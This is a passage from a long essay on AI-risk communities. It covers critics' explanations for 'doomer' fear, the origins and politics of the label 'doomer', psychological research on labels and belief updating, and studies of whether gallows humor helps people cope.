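Outside critics tend to be less gentle, and most don't share Valentine's view that the danger may be real. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the journalist Decca Muldowney write a newsletter that ridicules exaggerated claims about AI. Their *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) describes a "subculture" in the AI industry whose members are convinced that their work will produce "a machine god", which might be hostile. The three writers think the group's anxiety has spread to policymakers and to their own friends and families, and offer a reading list as reassurance.

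Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* treats people who fear AI and people who celebrate it as "two sides of the same coin". It argues that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable and that AI will be powerful, autonomous and ultimately beneficial if people handle it well. This describes some employees of AI companies, who fear what they are building and build it anyway, but not MIRI, which wants governments to halt frontier development and so can hardly think it inevitable.

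Nathan Hamiel (2026) responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, published on his blog Perilous Tech. He calls Coxon's warning "absolutely preposterous" and pictures him "huffing the fumes" of the factory in the title. He argues that people who have seen many films about murderous robots come to think the scenario is likely, not just possible. They suspend disbelief for the story, he says, and "many never resume after the story ends."

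He adds that doomers live in bubbles where they keep meeting other doomers, and that those with an audience make bolder claims to keep its attention. He also shares the suspicion that AI companies welcome such warnings as marketing, since "Powerful AI is profitable AI", and calls the habit the "human extinction humble brag".

Films are a weak explanation for why insiders are more afraid than everyone else, since nearly everybody has seen the same ones. A social bubble is more plausible, especially in group houses where colleagues live together. The commercial motive may explain why executives repeat the warnings, but it doesn't explain why an employee lies awake, and Coxon gave up equity when he left. The bubble explanation also implies that people believe the warnings, whereas executives could use them to attract investors without believing them.

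Hamiel also questions the danger itself. He wants anyone who predicts extinction to explain step by step how it would happen, and says that doomers never have specifics. He objects that surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, which he considers much more likely. He also says there is no evidence today for AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop. That last point has weakened because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, although people still direct the work. His demand for a mechanism is fair, and details about anyone's childhood or taste in films wouldn't provide one.

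### Why people are afraid, and whether they are right

These explanations account for why people feel afraid. Whether AI is likely to kill everyone is a separate question, which depends on what future systems will be able to do and whether people can control them. Someone with a lifelong terror of fire may smell smoke everywhere, and one of those times the kitchen may be burning. Her history is a good reason not to rely on her fear, but she still needs to check the kitchen.

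Suppose a woman has read the arguments and thinks there is a 10% chance of doom, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then she learns that a friend is terrified. If her friend would be twice as likely to feel terror if the danger were real, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If Valentine is right about the friend, the friend would be equally terrified either way, so the terror isn't evidence and she should stay at 10% rather than drop to zero.

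An explanation of the fear can still affect her estimate indirectly. A frightened community will probably produce more arguments for doom than against it, and polish them more carefully, so the number she has heard could mislead her. If her 10% rested partly on how many arguments she had heard, or on trust in her friends' judgment, she should lower it. She should then look for the best arguments from people who aren't afraid and check those too, since calm people can have motives of their own. Someone who owns stock in an AI company, for example, may prefer to think that its products are safe.

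Valentine mostly kept the question of what causes people's dread separate from the question of whether AI is dangerous. In 2025 he warned against using the reality of the danger to dismiss the emotional problem. A real danger doesn't show that a person's dread comes from it. But in "Here's the Exit" he also told readers that AI looked like such a threat because they were smart and were projecting an inner hell onto the world. That is a claim about whether AI is dangerous, and nothing he said about pain or the body supports it.

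To study the first question, one reader proposed giving people a standard mood questionnaire before and after they became convinced of AI risk, and another proposed comparing research by a group in "doom mode" with research by a sober one. Either study could show what fear does to people, but not anything about AI. One reader who recognized themselves in "Here's the Exit" thought that getting sober would once have been tremendously good advice for them, but still thought that AI might kill everyone.

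## "Doomer" as insult, description and self-label

Critics who think AI risk communities frighten themselves often call their members "doomers". Many members dislike the word, some use it about one another, and a few have adopted it for themselves. The word causes trouble partly because people borrowed it from other subjects, where its meaning was already unclear.

### From peak oil to AI

In the mid-2000s, people on internet forums discussed "peak oil", the point after which world oil production would only fall. Many of them expected industrial society to collapse as a result, and by 2008 some were calling themselves doomers. One, a Canadian named Paul Chefurka, ran a website that encouraged readers to adapt their homes for the collapse and consider not having children. A US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice for fellow doomers told them to "adopt a positive attitude". Some of these doomers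 had resigned themselves to collapse, while others were preparing for it.

In September 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the word a gloomier image. They had been drawing cartoon types with names based on "boomer", and the Doomer was a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". A year later the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay introduced "doomer" to readers who had never seen the cartoon. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that "doomist" writing about the climate leads to the same inaction as denial.

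By 2023 people were applying the word to AI. That March the blogger Scott Alexander published "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". In June, Cantrill and Leventhal (2023) devoted a podcast episode, *Okay, Doomer*, to rebutting AI "doom-mongering". Their title copies "OK boomer", a phrase younger people use to dismiss older ones without arguing, and it can also be used that way. Cantrill and Leventhal did argue, because they think the systems doomers imagine are incredibly hard to get right.

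### How much doom makes a doomer

The loosest definitions have little to do with extinction. Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. Someone who expects unregulated AI to destroy more good jobs than it creates could hold that view without thinking about human survival.

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, applies "doomer" to researchers and policy experts who warn that AI poses an existential risk. It says many of them prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety. This definition sets no minimum probability, so it would include a person who puts the risk at 5% and thinks that is far too high.

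Other people do have a threshold in mind. One LessWrong member assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party, who understood the word differently. The strictest definition requires believing that doom is inevitable. Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI, says that Dario Amodei's 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" defines doomerism this way. Stewart objected in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, saying that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would "just be relaxing" instead of trying to prevent it.

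Whether Alexander counts as a doomer depends on the definition. In his 2023 post, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 33%, and said it was very plausible that people would die but more likely that they would survive. That makes him a doomer by Obsolete's definition, but his estimate is far below 80%, let alone certainty, and the parentheses in his title were a fair attempt to convey this.

A person's p(doom) also doesn't predict whether they accept the label. Shapira calls himself a doomer and gives a p(doom) of about 50%. Stewart said 75% when pressed for a single number, but he tries not to use the word.

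Some of the confusion comes from mixing up a belief with a temperament. In a LessWrong argument over the words "optimist" and "pessimist", one commenter pointed out that each has two senses. A pessimist may be someone who thinks doom is likely or someone who is despondent. "Doomer" has the same problem, and the cartoon makes it worse. A woman can think doom is 90% likely and still work hard to prevent it and sing in the Solstice choir.

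Politicians and investors sometimes use the word for yet another set of beliefs. In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that five American companies were competing closely, so the fear that one model would dominate all the others looked far-fetched. This is evidence about the balance between companies, and a person could accept it and still expect those companies to lose control of their systems.

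### The case for avoiding the word

The LessWrong member who had asked around at the party wrote a post called "Some reasons to not say 'doomer'". It mainly argues that the noun turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says that doom looks likely on the evidence she has seen can say something different next month. If she identifies as a doomer, changing her mind also means giving up that identity, and perhaps disappointing friends who are still doomers. The post quotes the investor Paul Graham's claim that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity.

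The author also worried that the label would encourage tribalism. People tend to believe what those around them believe, so pessimists about AI already cluster together, and a name makes it easier to treat the cluster as a side. The author minded "rationalist" less because members chose it themselves and because, unlike a forecast of extinction, what it describes shouldn't change with each new piece of evidence about AI.

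The post recommends saying what one means, as in "people who assign 80+% to Doom". The author thought the clumsiness of this phrase might be an advantage, because it makes it slightly harder to talk about people, and talking about arguments is better. As shorter alternatives, the post suggests "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned". The author wasn't confident enough to tell everyone to stop saying "doomer", and invited objections.

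One commenter replied that changing one word would have a negligible effect because the tribalism comes from social media, where followers reward people for attacking the other side. This is probably right about X, but the author was mainly addressing acquaintances who had picked up the word without meaning any harm, and a small group of colleagues can change how it talks.

### The case for using it as a description

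Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, commented that people used "doomer" quite commonly at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, and at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the field. He said they often used it to describe a real cluster of views, without meaning it as an insult. The post's author said Raymond Arnold had also used it recently.

If the beliefs that "doomer" refers to do form a cluster, people need a name for it, and the proposed substitutes for "doomer" don't work very well. One commenter used "doomer" for a set of beliefs associated with MIRI and found "AI pessimist" too narrow because it captured only one of them. Another commenter found "AI pessimist" too broad. The term would also cover Emily Bender, who is pessimistic about AI but ridicules the idea that it will kill everyone.

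The bluntest defender of the word was a commenter who argued that people spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program were bound to be talked about. The commenter couldn't call them "AI safety" because Yudkowsky had given up that name, and his replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", had not caught on. Left to choose between being inaccurate and being rude, the commenter chose to be rude, but promised to switch once the group agreed on a name for itself.

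This is a good argument for having some short name, and Stewart sympathizes with journalists who have to refer quickly to a group most readers have never heard of. It is a weaker argument for "doomer", which is not very accurate because it can describe anyone from people who want AI regulated to people who are certain of extinction.

### The case for adopting it

Amanda Luce used the label to say who belonged. Royster reports that she wrote that the 2025 Solstice was "for us" just before calling it a service for "the AI Doomers", and that she reminded other rationalists that it is sometimes important to "do the rituals that we need for ourselves". Her use of "doomer" doesn't depend on a particular probability of doom, and the word's vagueness may even help, since people at 20% and at 90% can both feel included.

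Shapira wants to reach outsiders. He hosts a podcast called "Doom Debates", plays a jingle before asking guests for their p(doom), and republished one of his own interviews under the title *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*. He knows that Yudkowsky hates the word "doomer" and considers it a weapon against people like him. But Shapira thinks the word is workable because ordinary people don't find the idea behind it crazy. He says that about three-quarters of people with no technical background nod along when he suggests that AI might go rogue and kill everybody.

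Shapira's impression may be accurate, but it concerns how people react to the idea more than to the word. His listeners are agreeing with a statement about AI, and he concedes that many of them treat it as a drama that isn't quite real. They might still turn away from someone introduced as a doomer. Stewart agreed that the label is sticky and that fighting it is probably hopeless, which justifies tolerating it more than embracing it.

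Self-mockery may be a better reason to adopt the label. On another podcast, Shapira said that fearmongering gets a bad rap, but that sometimes "you gotta call the fearmonger to deliver some fear." After he has joked about himself this way, the audience learns nothing new when an opponent calls him a doomer.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Some people are called doomers without choosing the label. In November 2025 Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic and blamed it on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors close to effective altruism, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and put the total at more than $1 billion.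 Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

Weiss-Blatt's count supports part of this. The field does depend on a small number of rich donors, and she has a point in calling it top-down. But the $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research at AI companies as well as advocacy. The poll shows that Americans are warier than the Chinese, but not why.

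Americans mostly don't share the donors' worries about AI, which suggests that the donors' money didn't cause the distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people fear cheating, bias and losing their jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in research by the Seismic Foundation, the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. The foundation is a group of marketers who now work on AI safety, so it would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

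Sacks's phrase changes the meaning of "doomer" to someone who is part of an organized interest, so a listener can explain the warning by asking who paid for it. As Adelstein pointed out, the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious is not an argument against it.

The word has since become a common political attack. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump were calling the safety community "doomers" and accusing it of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". Posts about Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had appeared on a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name.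 That is a reason to ask how such rhetoric affects unstable readers, but the label "doomers" also covers thousands of people who have never encouraged violence.

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Sacks had already accused billionaires in 2025 of paying for the fear. Tenbarge (2026) also voiced suspicion after the resignation, but *I don't believe AI will kill us all* describes "AI doomerism" as part of a billionaire campaign to profit from the public's panic.

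### Silicon Valley's lowest-status label

Jasmine Sun, a writer who goes to the AI industry's parties and interviews its researchers off the record, has described "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers, she explained that she mainly meant its status among venture capitalists and startup founders. The label is less damaging at the leading AI companies, because many people who would count as doomers work there.

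Sun said that investors and founders disagree about a lot, but most believe technology is what makes life better. People who want AI to go faster have turned "doomer" into something close to a slur by presenting anyone who would slow it down as an enemy of progress. They say doomers would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and would still be peasants on farms. Founders can win admiration by showing off their lack of worry. Sun's examples of this "vice signaling" are Mechanize, which advertises that it will replace all human labor, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything".

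She thinks the main effect is on young people's career choices. A 22-year-old choosing between safety research and making models more capable may never weigh the arguments if safety research looks timid and capabilities work looks pioneering. Few people have the skills for either job, so even a modest change in their preferences could matter.

Sun talks to a lot of people and is well placed to notice what embarrasses them, but she hasn't counted anyone who turned away from safety work because of the label. Such people would be hard to find, since few would admit to it. Money is an obvious alternative explanation for such choices. Sun described a friend's group of doctoral students at Berkeley, about half of whom had decided to leave early for jobs at AI companies, and she connected moves like these with the fear of having no stake in an automated economy. Qureshi, who hosted the interview,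 adds in a summary that technical safety research seems better protected from the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. The label may therefore be a stronger deterrent for people considering policy or advocacy.

Sun said "doomer" had been an extremely effective insult in Washington because its users had tied AI safety to "woke" politics. Their opponents still raised money. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) calculates that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Of this, $44.4 million came from groups concerned with AI safety or hostile to the AI industry on populist grounds, and $27.9 million came from the "tech right". All 11 candidates the populist groups targeted lost. But many populists care more about jobs and data centers than extinction, so these results don't show that voters have come to view doomers more favorably.

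### What research on labels suggests

The argument for avoiding the word depends on a claim about nouns, and psychologists have tested a similar claim. In *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999), Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman told 115 children, aged five or seven, about imaginary people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children then heard a noun ("She is a carrot-eater") and half heard a verb phrase ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). The children who heard the noun thought it more likely that Rose had eaten carrots in the past, would keep eating them, and would eat them in other circumstances.

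By analogy, people may be more likely to expect a colleague to keep predicting doom whatever happens if they hear that she "is a doomer" than if they hear that she "thinks doom is likely". They may then not bother to show her new evidence. The title of Gelman and Heyman's paper suggests that not all their characters were defined by what they ate, so the effect may not be limited to habits. But the listeners were young children who knew nothing else about Rose, whereas colleagues in Berkeley know one another well.

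Adults are influenced by nouns too, including nouns they use for themselves. In *Being What You Say* (2004), Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji found that people judged their own preferences to be stronger after describing them with a noun than with a verb. But a taste for a soft drink differs from a belief about extinction, which people are expected to defend with reasons. Neither study tested whether people labeled with a noun are slower to change their minds.

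The case for adopting "doomer" has more direct support. In *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013), Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported ten experiments on people applying a derogatory word for their group to themselves. People who did this felt more powerful afterward, and observers saw them and their group as more powerful and judged the word less negative. Neutral words such as "woman" had no such effect. People were more willing to adopt an insult when their group had power, but feeling powerful as an individual made no difference.

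This fits AI risk communities quite well, since a group with wealthy donors, well-paid jobs and a Nobel laureate is secure enough to laugh at an insult. It also implies that adopting the word should help most where it still carries a stigma. An investor who calls herself a doomer at a startup party might remove some of that stigma, but a researcher who does the same at Constellation, where people already used the word neutrally, has little to remove.

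The experiments mostly concerned labels such as "queer", which refer to what people are. "Doomer" refers to a belief, which should change with the evidence, so successful reappropriation could do harm. If people enjoy calling themselves doomers and gain respect for it, they have more to give up when they begin to doubt that doom is likely. The LessWrong post made this point in advance. It said that the word might lose its sting, as "rats" did for rationalists, but that the problem of identity would probably remain.

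The third line of research concerns the insult's effect on its targets. In *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, Nyla Branscombe, Michael Schmitt and Richard Harvey (1999) surveyed African Americans about how much prejudice they faced, how strongly they identified with their group and their psychological well-being. Those who saw more prejudice tended to have lower well-being. But they also identified more with other African Americans, and this identification was associated with higher well-being, which offset part of the harm. The researchers call this the rejection–identification model. Applied to doomers, the model suggests that attacks on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" could bring their targets closer together.

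The study measured everything at one time, so it can't establish that rejection came first, although the statistical model that assumed this order fit the data better than the alternatives. Being Black in America also differs greatly from holding an unpopular opinion about AI. The history of racism is far worse, and a Black person can't escape prejudice by changing her mind, whereas someone tired of being called a doomer can drop the belief or stop mentioning it.

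*Rebels With a Cause* (2001), a later study by Jolanda Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues, found that people with body piercings identified more strongly with other pierced people when they were led to expect discrimination from the mainstream. People choose piercings and can take them out, so this group is a closer match to doomers. The study still shows only that rejection strengthens attachment to the group, not whether that attachment then hardens a belief about AI.

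### Would a doomer change their mind?

If the doomer identity entrenches the belief, self-described doomers should revise their p(doom) less than other people who see the same evidence. Measuring those revisions in percentage points would be misleading. Suppose a new alignment result is half as likely in a world headed for doom as in one that isn't. A reader who starts at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which should fall to 1 to 2, or about 33%. A reader who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which should fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The second reader may look stubborn for moving 8 points when the first moved 17, but both have halved their odds. A fair test would compare proportional changes in odds, or compare people who started with the same p(doom).

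People's own accounts of changing their minds don't settle much. Most of those interviewed for Obsolete said their timelines to dangerous AI had lengthened slightly over the previous year, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. So people whom journalists call doomers do respond to news. But expecting dangerous AI later doesn't mean thinking it less likely, and the interviewees remained just as committed to the cause. One of them, Stuart Russell, said the argument "isn't about imminence". That is a reasonable position, though it means that slow progress counts for little against the belief.

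Shapira told Stewart that his own p(doom) was "creeping up". In his experience, guests on his show almost never change their minds, but most of them come to argue against him, so if this is stubbornness, it isn't unique to doomers. According to the title of another Doom Debates episode, the economist Noah Smith's p(doom) had risen tenfold. Podcasters have much more reason to advertise a large change than a small one.

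*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) comes closest to measuring whether people worried about AI are more rigid than skeptics. The institute had 11 worried people and 11 skeptics study and discuss each other's arguments over several weeks. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's odds fell by about a quarter, and the skeptics' rose by about a fifth. Neither group moved far, but the worried group was no more rigid than the skeptics.

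With 22 participants, one person changing their mind could shift a median, and not everyone attributed their revisions to the discussions. The institute also grouped people by what they believed rather than by what they called themselves. A direct test would be to recruit people with the same p(doom), randomly assign half to write about being a doomer and half to write about thinking doom is likely, and then show everyone the same good and bad news about AI. If the label entrenches the belief, the first group should respond less to the good news. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

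## Does gallows humor help people cope?

People who joke about doom often say that it keeps them sane. Nobody seems to have tested this in AI risk communities. Experiments on humor and coping used volunteers looking at unpleasant pictures, the best long-term evidence comes from people grieving for a relative, and most studies of gallows humor itself are interviews with paramedics, nurses and police officers. Joking usually makes these people feel better for a while. It is much less certain whether the relief lasts, or whether someone who expects to die in the disaster she jokes about would feel it.

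### How a joke might help

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, including reappraisal, or seeing the threat differently. A woman who laughs at the thought of a company ending the world to meet a quarterly target has found something ridiculous in it, and it is hard to feel terror and amusement at once. Her estimate of the danger needn't change. If reappraisal is what helps her, the benefit should build up. After a year of daily jokes, bad news about AI should upset her less, even on days when she can't think of anything funny.

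A joke may also give her distance, so that she briefly sees her own death as if it were happening to a character in a film. The fear should come back when the moment passes, and she will need another joke tomorrow. If she does this every day for years, she may stop feeling much about the danger.

The relief from gallows humor may instead come from laughing with other people. *Sanity through Insanity*, an article on dark humor among US veterans, describes a view of such humor as a secret backstage code that builds camaraderie among people with similar experiences. If the relief comes from bonding, a joke about AI doom should help someone when she shares it in a Berkeley group house but do little for her when she is alone.

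The least flattering explanation is that joking helps people avoid their fear. Making a joke takes attention, which leaves less for dread. That is useful during a working day, but someone who jokes every time the fear comes up may never tell anyone about it or decide what to do, and may seem cheerful all year without feeling any better.

All of these explanations predict that she will feel better for the next few minutes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow people for longer or look at how they feel when nobody is laughing with them.

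### Joking about unpleasant pictures

Samson and Gross (2012), in *Humour as emotion regulation*, showed 40 people, mostly students in Switzerland, 30 pictures of subjects such as corpses, car accidents and dangerous animals. The participants first looked at each picture and rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Then they saw the pictures again and made good-natured jokes about ten of them, made mean-spirited jokes about another ten, and simply looked at the rest. In the researchers' examples for a picture of a snake with its prey, the good-natured joke was that someone had "bitten off more than they can chew", and the mean-spirited one was "Nourishing my future handbag."

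Negative emotion averaged 3.42 at first. It fell by 0.89 points when people joked good-naturedly, by 0.58 when they made mean-spirited jokes and by 0.26 when they only looked again. Positive emotion rose by 0.66 with good-natured jokes and by 0.32 with mean-spirited ones, and hardly changed when people only looked again. A repeat with 37 Stanford students gave similar results, as negative emotion fell by 0.78, 0.54 and 0.11 respectively. The students found both kinds of joke equally hard to make, so the advantage of the good-natured ones wasn't just that they took less effort.

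Good-natured jokes worked best, but even mean-spirited ones worked better than no joke. This suggests that a bitter remark about AI might bring some relief. But the participants were mocking pictures of other people and animals, not of their own future. They were also told to be funny and rated themselves moments later.

The two experiments couldn't show whether people needed the humor or only a new way of looking at the picture. Samson, Glassco and colleagues tested this in *Humorous Coping and Serious Reappraisal*, where 57 people joked about unpleasant pictures, reinterpreted them seriously or responded naturally. Joking was harder than serious reinterpretation but improved people's feelings more. When they saw the same pictures a week later, those who had joked still had the greater reduction in negative emotion. The effect of a brief distraction should have worn off by then, so this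 is some evidence that joking works through reappraisal, although people may just have remembered their jokes.

Humor also seems to help people who are vulnerable to depression. In *Is it worth turning a trigger into a joke?*, Braniecka, Hanć and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 55 patients who had recovered from major depression. Joking again lowered their negative emotions and raised their positive ones.

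*Differential effects of stress-related and stress-unrelated humor in remitted depression* bears more directly on gallows humor because it compared jokes about the source of a person's stress with jokes about something else. Both kinds raised positive emotions about equally, but jokes about something else did more to reduce negative emotions, distress and intrusive thoughts. The researchers had expected jokes about the source of stress to work better, according to PsyPost's *Study uncovers the psychological consequences of two distinct kinds of humor*.

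Gallows humor is always about the source of the stress, so this evidence suggests that a person frightened of AI might get more relief from a joke about something else than from one about AI. But the study measured only short-term effects, and no one in it turned to an unrelated subject that wasn't funny, so a distraction such as a crossword might have worked just as well.

### Laughing after a death

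*A study of laughter and dissociation* (Keltner and Bonanno, 1997) examined how bereaved adults laughed about their loss six months after it happened. It distinguished Duchenne laughter, in which the muscle around the eyes contracts, from laughter without this contraction, which is easier to fake. People who showed Duchenne laughter reported less anger and more enjoyment, were more detached from their distress and had better relationships. Strangers also responded to them more warmly. Non-Duchenne laughter had none of these associations.

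The detachment fits the idea that laughter gives people distance, and the warmer responses fit the idea that it brings them together. The benefit may also last, since Diminich and Bonanno (2014) cite this and related work as showing that people who expressed positive emotion early in bereavement recovered faster. But people who are already recovering well presumably find it easier to laugh. According to Teachers College's *Smile*, Bonanno's later research found both costs and benefits when survivors of childhood sexual abuse expressed positive emotion.

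The bereaved people laughed while talking about their loss, and nobody had asked them to be funny. A doom joke that has gone around the same office for two years probably gets mostly polite laughter, which wasn't associated with any benefits.

### Humor styles and depression

Someone who jokes about doom at every meal has a habit, and a laboratory session says little about habits. Most research on habitual humor uses the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues published in 2003. It scores everyone on four styles:

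- **Affiliative:** telling jokes and funny stories to amuse other people, strengthen friendships and ease tension.
- **Self-enhancing:** keeping a humorous outlook on one's own troubles, which a person can do alone. This is the closest to what Freud meant by humor.
- **Aggressive:** using sarcasm and ridicule to put other people down.
- **Self-defeating:** getting laughs by running oneself down, often in order to be accepted and to hide bad feelings.

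*A joke a day keeps the doctor away?* (Schneider, Voracek and Tran, 2018) pooled 37 studies with 12,734 participants. People who scored higher on affiliative and self-enhancing humor tended to have better mental health, with small to medium correlations. Those who scored higher on self-defeating humor tended to have worse mental health. Aggressive humor had no overall association with mental health.

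*Humor ist, wenn’s wirkt!* (Schneider, 2015), a thesis on the same question, reports that self-esteem had a correlation of 0.29 with self-enhancing humor, 0.25 with affiliative humor and −0.27 with self-defeating humor. A correlation of 0.29 corresponds to only about 8% of the variation in self-esteem between people. The thesis also lists 20 samples that included a measure of depression. More self-defeating humor went with more depression in 18 of them, with correlations of up to 0.34, while more self-enhancing humor went with less depression in all 20.

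Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Relation Between Humor Styles and Subjective Well-Being Vary Across Culture*, combined 85 studies of 27,562 people. The two healthier humor styles correlated at about 0.23 with good outcomes such as happiness, and the other two correlated at about 0.18 with bad outcomes such as anxiety. The results varied so much between studies that these links may be absent in some groups.

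The link between self-defeating humor and depression is some of the best evidence against the view that gallows humor helps people cope, but it doesn't show which comes first. Jiang and colleagues write that aggressive and self-defeating humor "damages" well-being, though their data fit equally well with depression leading people to make more jokes at their own expense.

A joke's style depends on how someone uses it, not only on its subject. The remark "I'll never have to pay off this mortgage" is self-enhancing if a man thinks of it alone on the train and feels better, and affiliative if he says it at dinner to relax a nervous guest. It is aggressive if he says it pointedly to a neighbor who trains models for an AI company, and self-defeating if he means that nothing he does is worth finishing. Counting doom jokes on LessWrong would therefore reveal little about how their authors are doing.

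The tone of the humor may be more informative. *Exploring Individual Differences in the Use and Endorsement of Dark Comic Styles* (2026) reviewed 21 studies that divided dark humor into sarcasm, cynicism, irony and satire. Sarcasm and cynicism were most consistently linked to poorer well-being. Irony was sometimes linked to anxiety and sometimes to insight and a sense of meaning. The review found little evidence linking any of the four styles to resilience, which weakens the case for recommending dark humor as a way to toughen up.

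Kinder humor may protect people who can't stop thinking about their problems. *Do humour styles moderate the association between hopelessness and suicide ideation?* cites a study of undergraduates prone to rumination, in which those who often used affiliative and self-enhancing humor felt less low. People who ruminate about AI forecasts might benefit in the same way, although these students were not ruminating about extinction.

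### What emergency and hospital workers report

Workers who deal with death mostly say that joking helps. In *Occupational Stress, Coping, and Resilience Among Emergency Nurses*, nurses described using humor for temporary relief when they couldn't immediately change what was causing the stress. One said, "Sometimes we joke just to stay sane." A nurse in the Kenyan study *Patient death and nurses’ coping strategies* said that a light remark during a resuscitation "really helps me", but she or he also said that joking was not necessarily a good thing.

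*The Use and Abuse of Dark Humour in Emergency Services* surveyed 190 staff from two police forces and one fire service region, using rating scales and open questions. The staff said that dark humor helped them deal with traumatic events and brought teams together, but that misusing it could alienate colleagues.

*Crime scene examiners' mental health*, a scoping review, reports that examiners use humor for distance and solidarity but hold it back in moments of grief, so knowing when not to joke seems to be part of the skill.

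Some workers also see drawbacks to dark humor. Mercer, Morgan and Lotto (2024) interviewed ten experienced paramedics for *A qualitative exploration of the views of paramedics* and concluded that dark humor supports resilience and camaraderie, but that relying on it chronically can harm mental health. In *Paramedic mental health literacy and psychiatric emergencies*, South African paramedics called such humor a way of coping but acknowledged that it could reduce their empathy for patients.

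These reports describe how joking feels, but they don't measure changes in distress. A paramedic who jokes after a bad call and feels better the next day might have felt better anyway after a night's sleep. Colleagues whom joking didn't help may have left the job before anyone interviewed them. *Relation Between Humor Styles and Psychopathological Symptoms in Healthcare Professionals* did measure symptoms, and found fewer among staff who favored affiliative and self-enhancing humor. But it measured humor and symptoms at the same time, so it can't show whether the humor reduced the symptoms, and it didn't study gallows humor specifically.

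Newcomers may find the jokes hard to take. In *Use of dark humour as a coping mechanism*, a student paramedic describes sitting wide-eyed through colleagues' jokes and hearing from a more experienced student that this reaction would soon pass. The writer wondered whether "coping" was just an excuse for an old-fashioned tradition, and began to appreciate the humor only after a job that required a debrief. This is one person's experience, and people new to AI safety can't come to appreciate the jokes in the same way, because they have no equivalent of a paramedic's first bad call. Some, like the reader who wept over "Death with Dignity", may be hurt before they get used to the jokes.

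### Cohn among the nuclear strategists

Getting used to the jokes can itself be a problem. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) described a year among civilian experts who planned for nuclear war. She arrived in 1984 as one of a group of college teachers attending a summer workshop. She found the experts charming and decent, but their gallows humor startled her, as did how casually they "blew up the world" while chatting over coffee.

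They joked about the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, pronouncing its initials, NEACP, as "kneecap". Few of them believed that the president would have time to board it. Cohn thought that making fun of the plane allowed them to discuss it seriously and keep working with the idea instead of rejecting it.

Jargon had a similar effect. The experts called dead civilians "collateral damage", and when Cohn asked questions in plain English they treated her as ignorant. She learned their language and enjoyed speaking it, and within a few weeks she no longer noticed what had shocked her. The more she used the jargon, the less she feared nuclear war, and she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

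Cohn's fear had gone down, which would have looked like success on a rating scale like the one Samson and Gross used. But she had joined the experts to think about nuclear war, and she had stopped thinking about its victims. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, Larkin (2025) summarizes the argument that such language let the strategists put off grappling with deadly consequences.

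Cohn's account comes from a single observer, and it can't separate the effect of the jokes from that of the jargon, which she discussed far more. She also blamed the strategists' theories, which counted surviving weapons instead of people, a problem that different wording would not have fixed.

Cohn's warning fits some AI jokes better than others. "P(doom)" is quick and fun to say, and people can compare their numbers without picturing anyone's death, whereas "AI notkilleveryoneism" refers to the killing directly. The speakers' position also matters, since Cohn's strategists talked as users of the weapons, while most people who joke about AI doom talk as its victims. Employees who joke about doom at the companies building the technology are closer to the strategists.

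### How far the evidence carries over

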